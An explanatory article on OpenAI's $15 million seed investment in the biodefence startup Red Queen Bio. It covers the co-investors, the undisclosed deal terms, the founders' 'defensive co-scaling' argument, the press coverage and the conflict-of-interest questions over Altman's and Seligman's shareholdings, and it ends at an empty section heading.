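# OpenAI's seed investment in Red Queen Bio: the terms, the investors and the dispute over them

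## The financing: amount, investors and undisclosed terms

On 13 November 2025, OpenAI said it would invest in Red Queen Bio, a startup that designs medical defences against biological threats, including ones that AI could help someone create. Seetharaman's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025), a Reuters story published the same day, reported that OpenAI led the $15 million round. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the founders' announcement listed three other participants: Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures. OpenAI is the only lead investor the founders named.

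Nikolai Eroshenko, the chief executive, and Hannu Rajaniemi, the executive director and a science fiction novelist, founded Red Queen Bio in 2025. Both came from HelixNano, a biotech company that has reached human trials and works on mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. Its Y Combinator profile, *Helix Nanotechnologies*, lists its targets as cancer, COVID and climate. HelixNano was already working with OpenAI on laboratory uses of AI before OpenAI invested in Red Queen Bio. Rajaniemi wrote at the launch that the models had invented new laboratory methods, which made both AI-designed drugs and AI-designed viruses look achievable, and that he and Eroshenko had spun out Red Queen Bio from HelixNano to build the defences. The founders argue that biological defences will fall behind unless they draw on the same models, computing power and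 capital that drive AI progress, an approach they call defensive co-scaling.

In a press release on 22 December, the company's law firm, Goodwin (2025), confirmed the spin-out, the $15 million figure and OpenAI's role as lead investor, but described the other backers only as "mission-aligned investors". Goodwin also said that Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Rajaniemi said at the launch that the company's governance puts the mission ahead of any single partnership, but did not describe that governance. In general, only a public benefit corporation's shareholders can go to court to enforce its purpose, which is one reason the investors' identities matter.

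### How a round like this works

A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares, or of rights to future shares, to outside investors. Typically one investor, the lead, negotiates the terms with the founders, and the others accept those terms or stay out. The central term is the price, usually quoted as a valuation. If investors put in $15 million and the company is valued at $60 million including the new cash (the "post-money" valuation), they own a quarter of it, whereas at a post-money valuation of $150 million they would own a tenth.

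Lead investors tend to ask for other rights along with their shares. Information rights entitle them to regular accounts and sometimes to budgets or technical updates. A pro rata right lets them buy enough shares in later rounds to maintain their percentage. Some also get a board seat, which carries a vote, or an observer seat, which lets them attend board meetings without voting. Seed investors don't get any of these automatically. An investor who buys rights to future shares often has very little formal say until those rights turn into shares.

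In a spin-out, a company turns part of itself into a new company, and the old company's shareholders may receive shares in the new one. Red Queen Bio therefore may well have had owners besides its founders before OpenAI invested, and the price of the round would have set the paper value of any shares they held. Critics of the deal object that OpenAI's leaders gained shares from it.

### Cerberus Ventures

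Cerberus Ventures is the early-stage arm of Cerberus Capital Management, a New York investment firm with about $70 billion in credit, real estate and other assets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cerberus Taps Former Cyberspace Ambassador to Boost Defense Bets* (2025). Cerberus Ventures says on its site that it invests in seed rounds and the Series A and Series B rounds that normally follow. It lists bio as one of its five fields, along with intelligence, energy and resources, essential infrastructure, and computing. It does not state on the site whose money it invests, though it offers founders the support of the wider firm.

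Biodefence suits Cerberus because of its venture investors' backgrounds. Christopher Darby, who runs venture investing across Cerberus, joined in 2023 after 17 years as president and chief executive of In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves the Central Intelligence Agency and other US intelligence agencies, according to his official Cerberus biography, *Christopher Darby*. Chenny Zhang, a managing director on the ventures team, came from In-Q-Tel a year later. Zhang had handled biotech and life sciences companies there and had earlier served at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, according to Cerberus' *Chenny Zhang*. Lawfare's contributor biography, also titled *Chenny Zhang*, adds a 2022 biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins. Zhang may have brought in the Red Queen Bio deal, but no source confirms this. The investment is also part of a wider push. Three weeks after the seed announcement,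 Cerberus hired Nathaniel Fick, a former US ambassador, to help expand its investments tied to national and economic security, Bloomberg Government reported.

The parent firm has a more direct link to the US government in Stephen Feinberg, who co-founded Cerberus in 1992 and is now deputy secretary of defense, the second most senior post at the Pentagon. The dates are these:

- In January 2025 Cerberus engaged Goldman Sachs to look into selling all or part of Feinberg's stake, people familiar with the matter told the reporters of Bloomberg Law's *Goldman Picked to Sell Cerberus Stake as Founder Joins Trump* (2025).
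- In February Feinberg promised to divest and disclosed assets worth at least $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Steve Feinberg Vows to Divest Cerberus Stake as Wealth Detailed* (2025).
- The ethics agreement allowed him to do this by moving the holdings into a trust for his adult children, and he also agreed to a screening process for his recusals, meaning the decisions he must stay out of because of a personal interest. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) set out both points in March, before the confirmation vote.
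- He took office on 17 March 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *Stephen A. Feinberg*. Frank Bruno has led Cerberus as chief executive since then.

Feinberg says that he has divested. His critics accept that he had to, but dispute how fully he has cut ties. *Stephen Feinberg*, a profile by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, points to a clause that lets him keep contracting with Cerberus for accounting, health cover and tax services. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pressed him on conflicts of interest over a missile defence programme, noting that he had committed to transferring the holdings to trusts that benefit his children.

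Feinberg's link to Cerberus does not directly involve Red Queen Bio. He had left the firm eight months before the seed round, no source connects him with the investment, and a share of a $15 million round is negligible for a $70 billion firm. The link would matter if the Defense Department bought Red Queen Bio's products, because his duty to stay out of Cerberus matters would then presumably extend to that purchase.

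### Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures

Fifty Years is a San Francisco venture firm that backs companies at their earliest stage. When it raised its third fund, of $90 million, it announced that the investors included 44 founders of technology companies worth a billion dollars or more, among them the founders of Skype, Spotify, GitHub and the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience. VCBeast's *Fifty Years*, a database entry, dates that fund to October 2021. It is not public whether the Red Queen Bio money came from that fund or a later one.

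Fifty Years says it will back any sector where a company can make very large returns and do social good, and it names synthetic biology, platform therapeutics and healthcare among its favourites. A startup that designs antibodies against future pandemics closely fits those interests. The firm has also moved towards AI safety. F4 Fund, another investor database, lists a January 2026 investment in Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

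Fifty Years may also have already been a shareholder in HelixNano, Red Queen Bio's parent. Boring Business Nerd's *Fifty Years* lists HelixNano among the firm's investments, and a company profile on YesPress names Fifty Years as an early HelixNano backer, around 2017. Neither is a primary source, so this is unconfirmed, but the two listings agree and it is quite plausible. If so, its investment in the offshoot followed a common practice in venture capital, but made it a less independent check on the price than a new investor would have been.

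Halcyon Futures differs from the other two participants in being a nonprofit as well as an investor. Mike McCormick, a former partner at a venture firm managing more than $1 billion, founded it to make grants, invest and start new organisations in AI security and what he calls global resilience. Shaughnessy (2025), in *Mike McCormick*, the notes to a podcast interview from the month before the seed round, describes the model as "nonprofit first, fund second". In a profile copied in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, McCormick says that in two years Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organisations and companies, which went on to raise over $300 million. *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, a mentor page from the AI safety training programme MATS, lists biosecurity among the areas covered by Matican, a Halcyon investor and grantmaker. Of the three participants, Halcyon has the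 stated purpose closest to Red Queen Bio's own.

It is unclear who funds Halcyon and which part of it invested. The founders named Halcyon Futures, the nonprofit, but Preqin's *Red Queen Bio*, an entry in a commercial database of private investments, lists Halcyon Ventures, Halcyon's separate investment fund. The nonprofit would keep any profit on its shares, while a fund would normally pass most of it on to its own investors. The founders' account is the better evidence, though founders sometimes use a familiar name for whichever legal entity signed the papers.

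### What the parties have not published

Beyond the headline amount and the four names, almost nothing about the terms is public. The gaps are:

- the valuation, before or after the new money;
- how much of the $15 million came from OpenAI, and what percentage of the company that bought;
- the type of security, which could be preferred shares at a fixed price, a loan that converts into shares, or a SAFE (a "simple agreement for future equity", under which the investor pays now and receives shares when a later round sets a price);
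- any board or observer seat, for OpenAI or for anyone else;
- which OpenAI entity made the investment;
- the date on which the deal closed, since Reuters reported in November that OpenAI "will invest" and Goodwin's release came almost six weeks later.

OpenAI's percentage stake is its investment divided by the post-money valuation, and neither number has been disclosed. If it invested $10 million at a $60 million valuation, it would own about 17 percent. If it invested $8 million at $150 million, it would own a little over 5 percent. Both examples are hypothetical, but they fit everything the parties have said. A 17 percent stake, particularly with a board seat, would give OpenAI real influence over a company that says it works with frontier labs in general, meaning the developers of the most capable AI models, some of which compete with OpenAI. If the security was a SAFE, OpenAI may have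 owned no shares on the day of the announcement.

Seetharaman, Goodwin and the founders all identify the investor only as "OpenAI". JustRaised's *Red Queen Bio*, an entry in a funding database, names the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that has raised money from outside partners. The difference matters because a stake held by the fund would largely benefit those partners rather than OpenAI. Different people might also have approved the deal, depending on which entity invested.

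The JustRaised entry is poor evidence, however. It leaves out the other three investors, and its account of how the company will spend the money (product development, hiring, "go-to-market operations") reads like a template for any software startup. OpenAI had also backed another biosecurity startup, Valthos, in October 2025, and TechInformed identifies the Startup Fund as the investor in that deal. Someone compiling a database could easily have assumed that the fund had also invested in Red Queen Bio. The fund may still be the investor, but nobody involved has said so.

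Some databases list additional investors, including Dhuna Ventures and LongeVC, but the founders did not list either one. They could be small investors the founders left out, HelixNano shareholders that a database carried over to the new company, or errors. They are best treated as unconfirmed until a party to the deal names them.

### The later $21 million

Red Queen Bio has since raised more money. On 28 September 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* that the total was $36 million, citing The Wall Street Journal. The company's first AI-designed antibodies target influenza, including bird flu, and it expects to begin testing in people in 2027.

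The other $21 million, more than half of the company's known funding, came from outside the $15 million seed round that OpenAI led. Constantin does not say who supplied it, when, or on what terms. OpenAI may have contributed again. If it did not, any new shares would have reduced its percentage. A "total raised" figure can also include grants or loans, which would not change ownership. Preqin still lists $15 million as the total raised, most likely because the entry is out of date.

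The extra money is unrelated to RQ Bio, a London company with a similar name. That company raised $115 million in June 2026 for its own flu antibody, Alvarado reported in *Investors pour $115M into RQ Bio* (2026).

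## The backers' case, and how the press presented it

The founders' case for Red Queen Bio starts from the claim that AI drug design and AI virus design will advance together. In his launch statement of November 2025, Rajaniemi said HelixNano's work with OpenAI had convinced him of this, and that a world with breakthrough AI drugs would therefore need new biological defences too.

Rajaniemi doesn't expect governments to supply those defences in the usual way. He describes traditional biodefence as dealing with threats that hardly change, on budgets that hardly grow. He wrote that biological risk now grows exponentially with AI capabilities, and that trillions of dollars of computing power are driving those capabilities. The founders therefore don't think a somewhat larger government grant would solve the problem. As an invented example, if the risk doubled every year while a biodefence budget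 grew by 3 percent, after five years the risk would be 32 times as large and the budget 1.16 times.

### Defensive co-scaling and d/acc

Defensive co-scaling has a technical side and a financial side. On the technical side, the company says it works with frontier labs to map the biological threats that AI could make possible, then develops medical countermeasures before anyone has built those threats. It wants this work to improve as the models improve, so it relies on the leading models, laboratory automation and reinforcement learning.

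In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A computer can often score code in seconds, but to score an antibody design, a person or a machine has to make the antibody and measure how tightly it binds to the virus. Automation matters because a faster laboratory produces more scores. Constantin describes a loop of this general kind at Red Queen Bio, in which AI proposes antibodies, the company grows cells to produce and test them, and the results go back into the models.

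The idea owes a lot to d/acc, which Rajaniemi credits as an inspiration. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc. He favours technologies that defend over technologies that attack, and wants to spread power widely instead of leaving it with a few companies or governments. Rajaniemi doubts that purely defensive capabilities can come first, because he thinks they have to build on general ones. He also doubts that decentralisation alone can keep defenders ahead. Writing *Darkome*, his thriller about near-future biotechnology, partly changed his mind about that.

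These disagreements explain why a frontier lab makes sense as a backer. If defenders need the best general models, they need the few companies that have them. Someone who takes decentralisation more seriously than Rajaniemi does could reasonably see a defence company that depends on OpenAI as part of the problem. Co-scaling also gives nobody a reason to slow AI development, since the defences improve only as the models do.

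The premise that risk grows exponentially is the least supported part of the argument. Rajaniemi offered no measurements to support it at the launch. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks in viral genetics. The completion rate for the whole workflow was 5.2 percent among those with access to AI models and 6.6 percent among those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the trial used models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, which are far weaker than today's, and it didn't test how much AI helps trained biologists. The founders' case also really only requires the threat to grow faster than biodefence budgets, which is much easier to believe.

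### OpenAI's reasons and its other biodefence support

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, spoke to Reuters for the company when it announced the investment. Seven months later, OpenAI explained its thinking much more fully in an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its own evaluations show advanced models can meaningfully help with biology work, and that it expects this ability to keep spreading. It therefore wants trusted partners to build strong defences "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". Speeding up medical countermeasures is one of the plan's five parts.

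This is close to the founders' reasoning, and it has an obvious weakness. OpenAI treats the spread of these capabilities as inevitable, although its own releases affect how fast they spread. The company does not deny that its products carry the risk. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI says it switched on extra safeguards for ChatGPT agent because it was the first model the company treated as highly capable in biology. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, four months before the seed round.

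Red Queen Bio was OpenAI's second biosecurity investment in three weeks. On 24 October 2025, Valthos, a nine-person New York startup that builds software to defend against bioweapon attacks, announced that it had raised $30 million from OpenAI, Founders Fund and Lux Capital, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Backs a New Venture Trying to Thwart AI Bio-Attacks* (2025). That was twice what Red Queen Bio raised, but OpenAI's share of either round is not public.

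OpenAI's later support has mostly been access to its models. In May 2026 it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved developers sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, and helps them launch their products. At the same time it extended access to selected government partners and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which aims to cut the time needed to develop vaccines against new epidemics to 100 days. OpenAI's applicant page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, lists medical countermeasures among the work eligible for free use.

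In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit, with £100 million of public money. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access through Rosalind Biodefense, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that neither company's contribution is cash. Credits presumably cost OpenAI less to provide than their list price.

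OpenAI has backed biodefence repeatedly, through several routes, for a year, so it is hard to dismiss the Red Queen Bio investment as a one-off publicity exercise. OpenAI has also shown that it can support biodefence without buying shares, so investing in the company was a choice. It had a good reason to invest, because a company developing drugs has to pay for laboratories, staff and eventually trials, and model credits cover none of those. But a grant would also have covered them, and would have raised fewer questions about who stood to profit.

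### What more computing power can speed up

The technical side of co-scaling works only if the whole path to a usable drug gets faster, and so far the evidence of speed comes from the early steps. AbTherx (2026), a Californian antibody company, said in a press release about its partnership with Red Queen Bio that the two companies started work within a few weeks of first contact and produced their first antibody data in under three months.

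AbTherx supplies mice that carry human antibody genes, so their antibodies resemble human ones. Red Queen Bio chooses the targets and contributes its mRNA and AI methods, including a way of immunising against several targets at once. Even the discovery stage therefore relies partly on live animals, whose immune systems need time to respond. Red Queen Bio has the right to develop and sell the resulting antibodies, while AbTherx receives research payments and may later receive milestone payments and royalties.

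Safety tests, clinical trials, manufacture and regulatory approval follow discovery. If discovery takes three months and everything else takes five years, making discovery instantaneous shortens the total by less than 5 percent. These numbers are again illustrative, but OpenAI concedes the problem. It wrote in the action plan that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on things like laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems. It asked governments to fund testing facilities, modernise their purchasing and support extra manufacturing capacity.

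The slow steps limit Red Queen Bio's own schedule. The company launched in November 2025, had antibody data by January 2026, and plans its first clinical trials for 2027. After influenza, it wants to target coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox, according to Constantin.

Influenza is a sensible place to start. People catch it every year, so a trial can measure whether the drug prevents illness, and the drug would have a market even if no one builds a bioweapon. A company can't ethically run that sort of trial for a virus that isn't circulating. US regulators can approve some countermeasures based on animal studies and human safety data, but that still takes years.

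This choice means the first product won't test the thesis very well. Others are pursuing broad flu antibodies without any theory of co-scaling. In September 2025, researchers reported that an antibody cocktail had protected mice from nearly every flu strain they tested, including avian ones, according to The Jackson Laboratory's *A 'universal' therapy against the seasonal flu?* (2025). A working flu antibody would show that Red Queen Bio can make a drug, but not that its defences improve as fast as the models do.

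The founders have two decent replies to the worry about slow steps. The first is that they intend to do the slow work early. Olivia Scharfman, a biotechnology fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that attackers can take as long as they like, whereas "we don't have years to design a countermeasure". An antibody that has already passed its safety trials and is in storage avoids that problem, provided it works against the virus that appears. This is a serious limitation, because someone using AI to design a virus could try to make it evade known antibodies.

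The other reply is that better design can ease the later steps. "The tighter they bind, the less of them you need," Eroshenko told the Journal. If a redesigned antibody works at a tenth of the dose, the same factory can protect ten times as many people. This is probably the best argument that computing power can help with manufacture. Better design helps much less with trials, which have to wait for human bodies to respond, or with approval. Regulators could still adapt. Stan reported that the UK medicines regulator will work with the new biosecurity lab on how to regulate AI-designed medicines.

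### Who pays for a drug against a threat that has not appeared

Governments are the usual buyers of such a drug, and they tend to buy after an attack. US biodefence spending rose from roughly $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, after the anthrax letters. Much of that money went on anthrax. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that one anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half the budget of the national emergency stockpile over the previous decade. Budgets can jump, so Rajaniemi is not quite right that they are flat, but the increases come late and go towards the last threat.

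He proposes what he calls financial co-scaling. Governments can't increase biodefence budgets exponentially, he argues, but they can create market incentives, as they have in other safety-critical industries. He said Red Queen Bio was discussing this with policymakers in the US and abroad, borrowing ideas from catastrophe insurance, and working with the AI labs on what might scale. He also expects AI's investors to help because, in his view, they won't tolerate an unpriced risk of another COVID or something worse.

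Rajaniemi did not spell out how the insurance would work, but here is one plausible version. Suppose an AI company were liable for a pandemic that its model helped cause, and that such a pandemic had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and an insurer would charge at least that. A stockpiled antibody that cut the expected damage by a tenth would be worth $100 million a year to the insurer or the AI company, even if nobody ever used it. Red Queen Bio would then have a customer before the threat appeared, and the customer would pay more as the risk grew.

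That example depends on the AI company being liable. Otherwise, the people who fall ill and the governments that treat them bear most of the loss, and the company has little financial reason to insure against it. Investors with money across the economy would suffer too, but each does better if someone else pays for the antibody. Before COVID, investors tolerated a good deal of pandemic risk. A law requiring AI companies to carry such insurance could fix this, but it would need political support that the founders can't supply themselves.

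Rajaniemi was fairly open that the business model was unfinished, saying the company was committed to solving it. The wider movement is in a similar position. Richard Moulange, who thinks that speeding up defensive technology may be the most important strategy against extreme AI risks, complained in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that nobody seemed to have got beyond the slogans and worked out what it requires. Red Queen Bio has gone further on the science, with antibodies in development and a date for trials, but to pay for its work it still has mainly venture capital and the hope of finding a business model.

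### How the press covered it

Most coverage presented Red Queen Bio as a way to reduce risk, which is how the company presents itself. Reuters led with the aim of blocking AI-enabled bioweapons, but it also disclosed that OpenAI leaders had personal shareholdings connected to the deal, so the possible conflict of interest was public from the first day.

TechInformed's short article *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity* mostly repeats the founders' announcement of the spin-out, the investors, and the plan to map threats and prepare countermeasures. It does mention the Valthos investment, which at least shows readers that the deal was not isolated. It leaves out the shareholdings and does not comment on an AI developer paying for defences against the misuse of AI.

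The biotech trade press said even less about the funding. PharmiWeb, a pharmaceutical news site, carried the AbTherx press release, which is about mice and antibodies and does not mention OpenAI. The episode description for Core Memory's *The Startup Trying to Save Us From AI Bioweapons* (2026), a May podcast interview with Rajaniemi, does not mention OpenAI either. It focuses on his novels and on the company's efforts to outthink bad actors and rogue AI systems.

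By September 2026 the company had a product to discuss, and the coverage had become more specific. Constantin, relaying The Wall Street Journal's report for the technology site The Next Web, gave the first targets, the trial date and the total raised. The article's opening sentence says the startup is backed by OpenAI and that its targets include viruses AI could one day help create, but it does not remark on the connection. Constantin lists the seed investors further down, without mentioning the shareholdings there. Bloomberg's Valthos story had opened similarly, with a terrorist using AI to engineer a virus, and named OpenAI among the investors a few lines later.

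The founders would not want to hide that an AI developer is funding the defence, because co-scaling calls for such funding. But their argument does not require OpenAI's leaders to own any part of Red Queen Bio, and a reader who relied on TechInformed would not have known that there was a question about personal shareholdings.

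## The objection that OpenAI's leaders had a personal stake

In the November 2025 Reuters story, Seetharaman named three people at OpenAI with a financial interest in the deal. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive on OpenAI's board, had both invested in HelixNano and were to receive Red Queen Bio shares. Jason Kwon, who spoke for OpenAI about the investment, had an indirect interest through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which lists HelixNano among its companies. OpenAI valued Kwon's interest at under $2,500.

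A sum that small is unlikely to sway anyone, so the objection is about Altman and Seligman. Altman invested several years before OpenAI did. *mRNA pioneer and founder turned investor Carina Namih joins Plural*, written by the investor Hogarth in 2023, lists him among HelixNano's early backers, along with former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Fifty Years. Hogarth's list also supports the database entries that show Fifty Years as an early HelixNano investor. The date of Seligman's investment is not public.

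These stakes are shareholdings, and no source shows that OpenAI has a board seat, an observer or an adviser at Red Queen Bio, or that Altman, Seligman or Kwon holds such a post. Goodwin, the law firm that handled both the spin-out and the seed round, mentioned no such role, though law firms rarely list observers in press releases. Red Queen Bio has tested OpenAI's models, but that work gives OpenAI no vote at the company.

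Altman sits on the board of Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that OpenAI backed in January 2026, but owns no shares in it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). He was also chairman of Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and a very large shareholder in it.

### How the round put a value on their shares

The spin-out gave HelixNano's shareholders, including Altman and Seligman, shares in Red Queen Bio in addition to those they already held. The new shares had no agreed value until an outside investor bought in. As lead investor, OpenAI would normally have negotiated that value, and so helped set what Altman's and Seligman's new shares were worth on paper.

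The real valuation is undisclosed, so these numbers are invented. Suppose Red Queen Bio is valued at $60 million after the round, with the new investors owning 25 percent, HelixNano's shareholders 60 percent, and the founders and staff 15 percent. Someone who owns 1 percent of HelixNano then gets 0.6 percent of Red Queen Bio, worth $360,000. Now suppose OpenAI agrees to a $150 million valuation for the same $15 million, and the other owners divide the rest in the same proportions.

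| Invented example | $60 million valuation | $150 million valuation |
|---|---|---|
| New investors' share | 25% | 10% |
| HelixNano shareholders' combined share | 60% | 72% |
| Share of a 1% HelixNano holder | 0.6% | 0.72% |
| Paper value of that holder's shares | $360,000 | $1.08 million |

At the higher price, the HelixNano shareholder's stake is worth three times as much on paper, while OpenAI and the other investors get less than half as much of the company. Altman was running OpenAI, which as a buyer should want a low price, but he was also one of the existing owners, who should want a high one.

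Altman would lose almost nothing personally if OpenAI overpaid, whereas most chief executives would lose something because they own a lot of their company's shares. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026), which cites a Vanity Fair interview. His salary in 2024 was $66,000, according to Business Today, and much of his wealth is in outside companies. Altman told Vanity Fair that he regrets not taking the stock, and called his lack of equity "this big trust-destroying thing".

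The objection is that OpenAI, which a nonprofit governs, invested in a startup whose shares its own chief executive, Altman, and a director were about to receive. It doesn't depend on Altman having been greedy or on OpenAI having overpaid, because those shares would be worth more in a company with $15 million in the bank than in one that couldn't raise money.

The shareholders' gain is easy to overstate, though. The $15 million goes to the company, not to them. Some of the value was already in their HelixNano shares, and moving it into a new company doesn't make them richer. Seed investors often get preferred shares, which pay out first if the company is sold, so ordinary shares can be worth much less than the headline price implies. Shares in a company this young are also hard to sell.

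But shareholders can benefit from the paper value of their shares before selling, for example by borrowing against them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line, which he used to fund more investments, according to Business Today. Nobody has said that the collateral included HelixNano or Red Queen Bio shares.

### OpenAI's reply, and how far recusal goes

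OpenAI told Reuters that Altman, Seligman and Kwon took no part in approving the investment. The chief compliance officer and the board members without a conflict approved it.

This is a reasonable answer, and better than many private companies would give. Recusal keeps people with an interest from casting the deciding vote. Disclosure, which in this case came on the day of the announcement, lets others treat the decision with suitable caution. OpenAI also could not have invested in this team without a conflict, because Altman already owned shares in the parent company.

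However, the reply that Altman did not approve the investment leaves open whether he suggested it. It is not public who suggested it. OpenAI's researchers were already working with HelixNano, so the idea could easily have come from them or from the founders.

In May 2026, when Altman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer asked what his recusal from OpenAI's dealings with Helion had meant in practice. Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

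Altman took part in negotiating OpenAI's 2024 content agreement with Reddit, in which he then had a large stake. He said that other people were in the room, that the board was to approve the final terms, and that this was "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". According to GeekWire, he also said that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had wanted him there because he had the most context.

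That may have been sensible in Reddit's case. But it means that an OpenAI executive can introduce a deal, recommend it and help negotiate it, and still count as recused. If OpenAI used the word the same way for Red Queen Bio, its statement to Reuters could be accurate even if Altman started the deal, though there is no evidence that he did.

It is also unclear who set the price. A compliance officer is well placed to check that people with a personal stake stayed out of the decision, but not to judge whether a new biotech company is worth $60 million or $150 million, so someone else at OpenAI presumably negotiated the valuation. A startup with no product has no obvious market price, which gives a lead investor wide discretion over the valuation. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by letting Cerberus Ventures or another outsider lead the round, or by getting an independent valuation. Altman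 and Seligman could also have promised to give away any profit. None of them has said they took any of these steps.

Staff may also not feel free to judge an investment that benefits their chief executive. The best evidence again comes from Helion. The Journal reported that some employees were uneasy about Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest in it, and avoided an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court. That is not quite the same as fearing Altman, but a review works badly if the reviewers don't want to write down what they think.

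Some of Altman's senior colleagues also have financial ties to him. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed in court that he holds stakes in two Altman-backed startups and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Musk's lawyers argued that financial incentives had compromised Brockman's independence. No source connects Brockman with the decision to invest in Red Queen Bio.

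Directors are more independent of the chief executive than employees are, because they can dismiss him. OpenAI's previous board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and the Journal reported that some of the directors who voted to remove him felt they couldn't tell how he might gain from the deals he was making. He returned within days. The new board tightened its conflict policies and set up an audit committee, but never published the details. OpenAI's short statement about Red Queen Bio is therefore one of the few public accounts of how it handles a possible conflict of interest.

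Critics still doubt the board's independence. In May 2026, the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, argued that the board lacks adequate safeguards. However, the text messages it cited concern Microsoft's influence over the board, not Altman's investments.

The size of Altman's and Seligman's holdings is not public. OpenAI gave a figure for Kwon's interest, which was the least likely of the three to cause concern. Altman's early investment in HelixNano could have left him with a trivial share of Red Queen Bio or with several percent of it. Outsiders would learn more from comparable figures for Altman and Seligman than from any further description of the approval process.

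### The 2026 inquiries into Altman's investments

The Red Queen Bio deal attracted little official attention, but Altman's other investments attracted a great deal. In April 2026, the Journal reported on two companies in particular, Helion and Stoke Space. Altman had approached Stoke, a rocket maker, in the summer of 2025 and suggested that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through the couple's family office, a link that nobody had reported before. People close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active.

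On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman. Its chairman, James Comer, said the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money invested in startups was artificially raising the value of companies in which an executive or director had an interest. This closely matches the worry about Red Queen Bio, but the letter mentions neither Red Queen Bio nor HelixNano, and its main example is Helion. Comer asked for a briefing from an officer who oversees the audit committee, and for every conflict-of-interest policy OpenAI has had for its directors and officers, by 22 May. Those policies would presumably include the rules that applied to the Red Queen Bio approval.

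Four days later, in Musk's trial, his lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025. Altman's stake in Helion was worth $1.7 billion, his stake in the payments company Stripe $633 million, and his stake in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing, $258 million. The other companies were Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then, the chipmaker Cerebras, Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio.

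Red Queen Bio and HelixNano were not among the nine that Reuters named. Their absence is slightly odd, because the valuation date fell after the seed round and HelixNano had worked with OpenAI. Size alone may not explain it, since Altman's Cerebras stake was worth only $3.2 million. But their absence doesn't prove that he owned no part of them, because whoever drew up the list may not have counted an investment as doing business, he may not yet have received his shares, or his holding may have been tiny.

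On the same day, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, which does not mention Red Queen Bio. They were concerned about public employees' pensions. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported their argument that state funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares once index funds included the company. The SEC declined to comment.

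Altman denied Musk's claims and said he had stayed out of the key discussions with companies he had invested in. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told the court that Altman had been "transparent" and had recused himself over Helion, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a nonprofit, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Arab News' *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late* reported that Musk said he would appeal. No findings from the House inquiry appear to be public.

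A stock market listing might eventually reveal more. OpenAI had filed confidentially for one by the end of June, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected a listing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with companies in Altman's portfolio. But Altman has ruled out listing in 2026. Even a public filing might leave out Red Queen Bio, because US rules generally don't require a company to report a deal if its insiders' only interest is a combined stake of less than 10 percent in the other party. The 0.6 percent holder in the invented example would be far below that threshold.

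### How the deal compares with Helion

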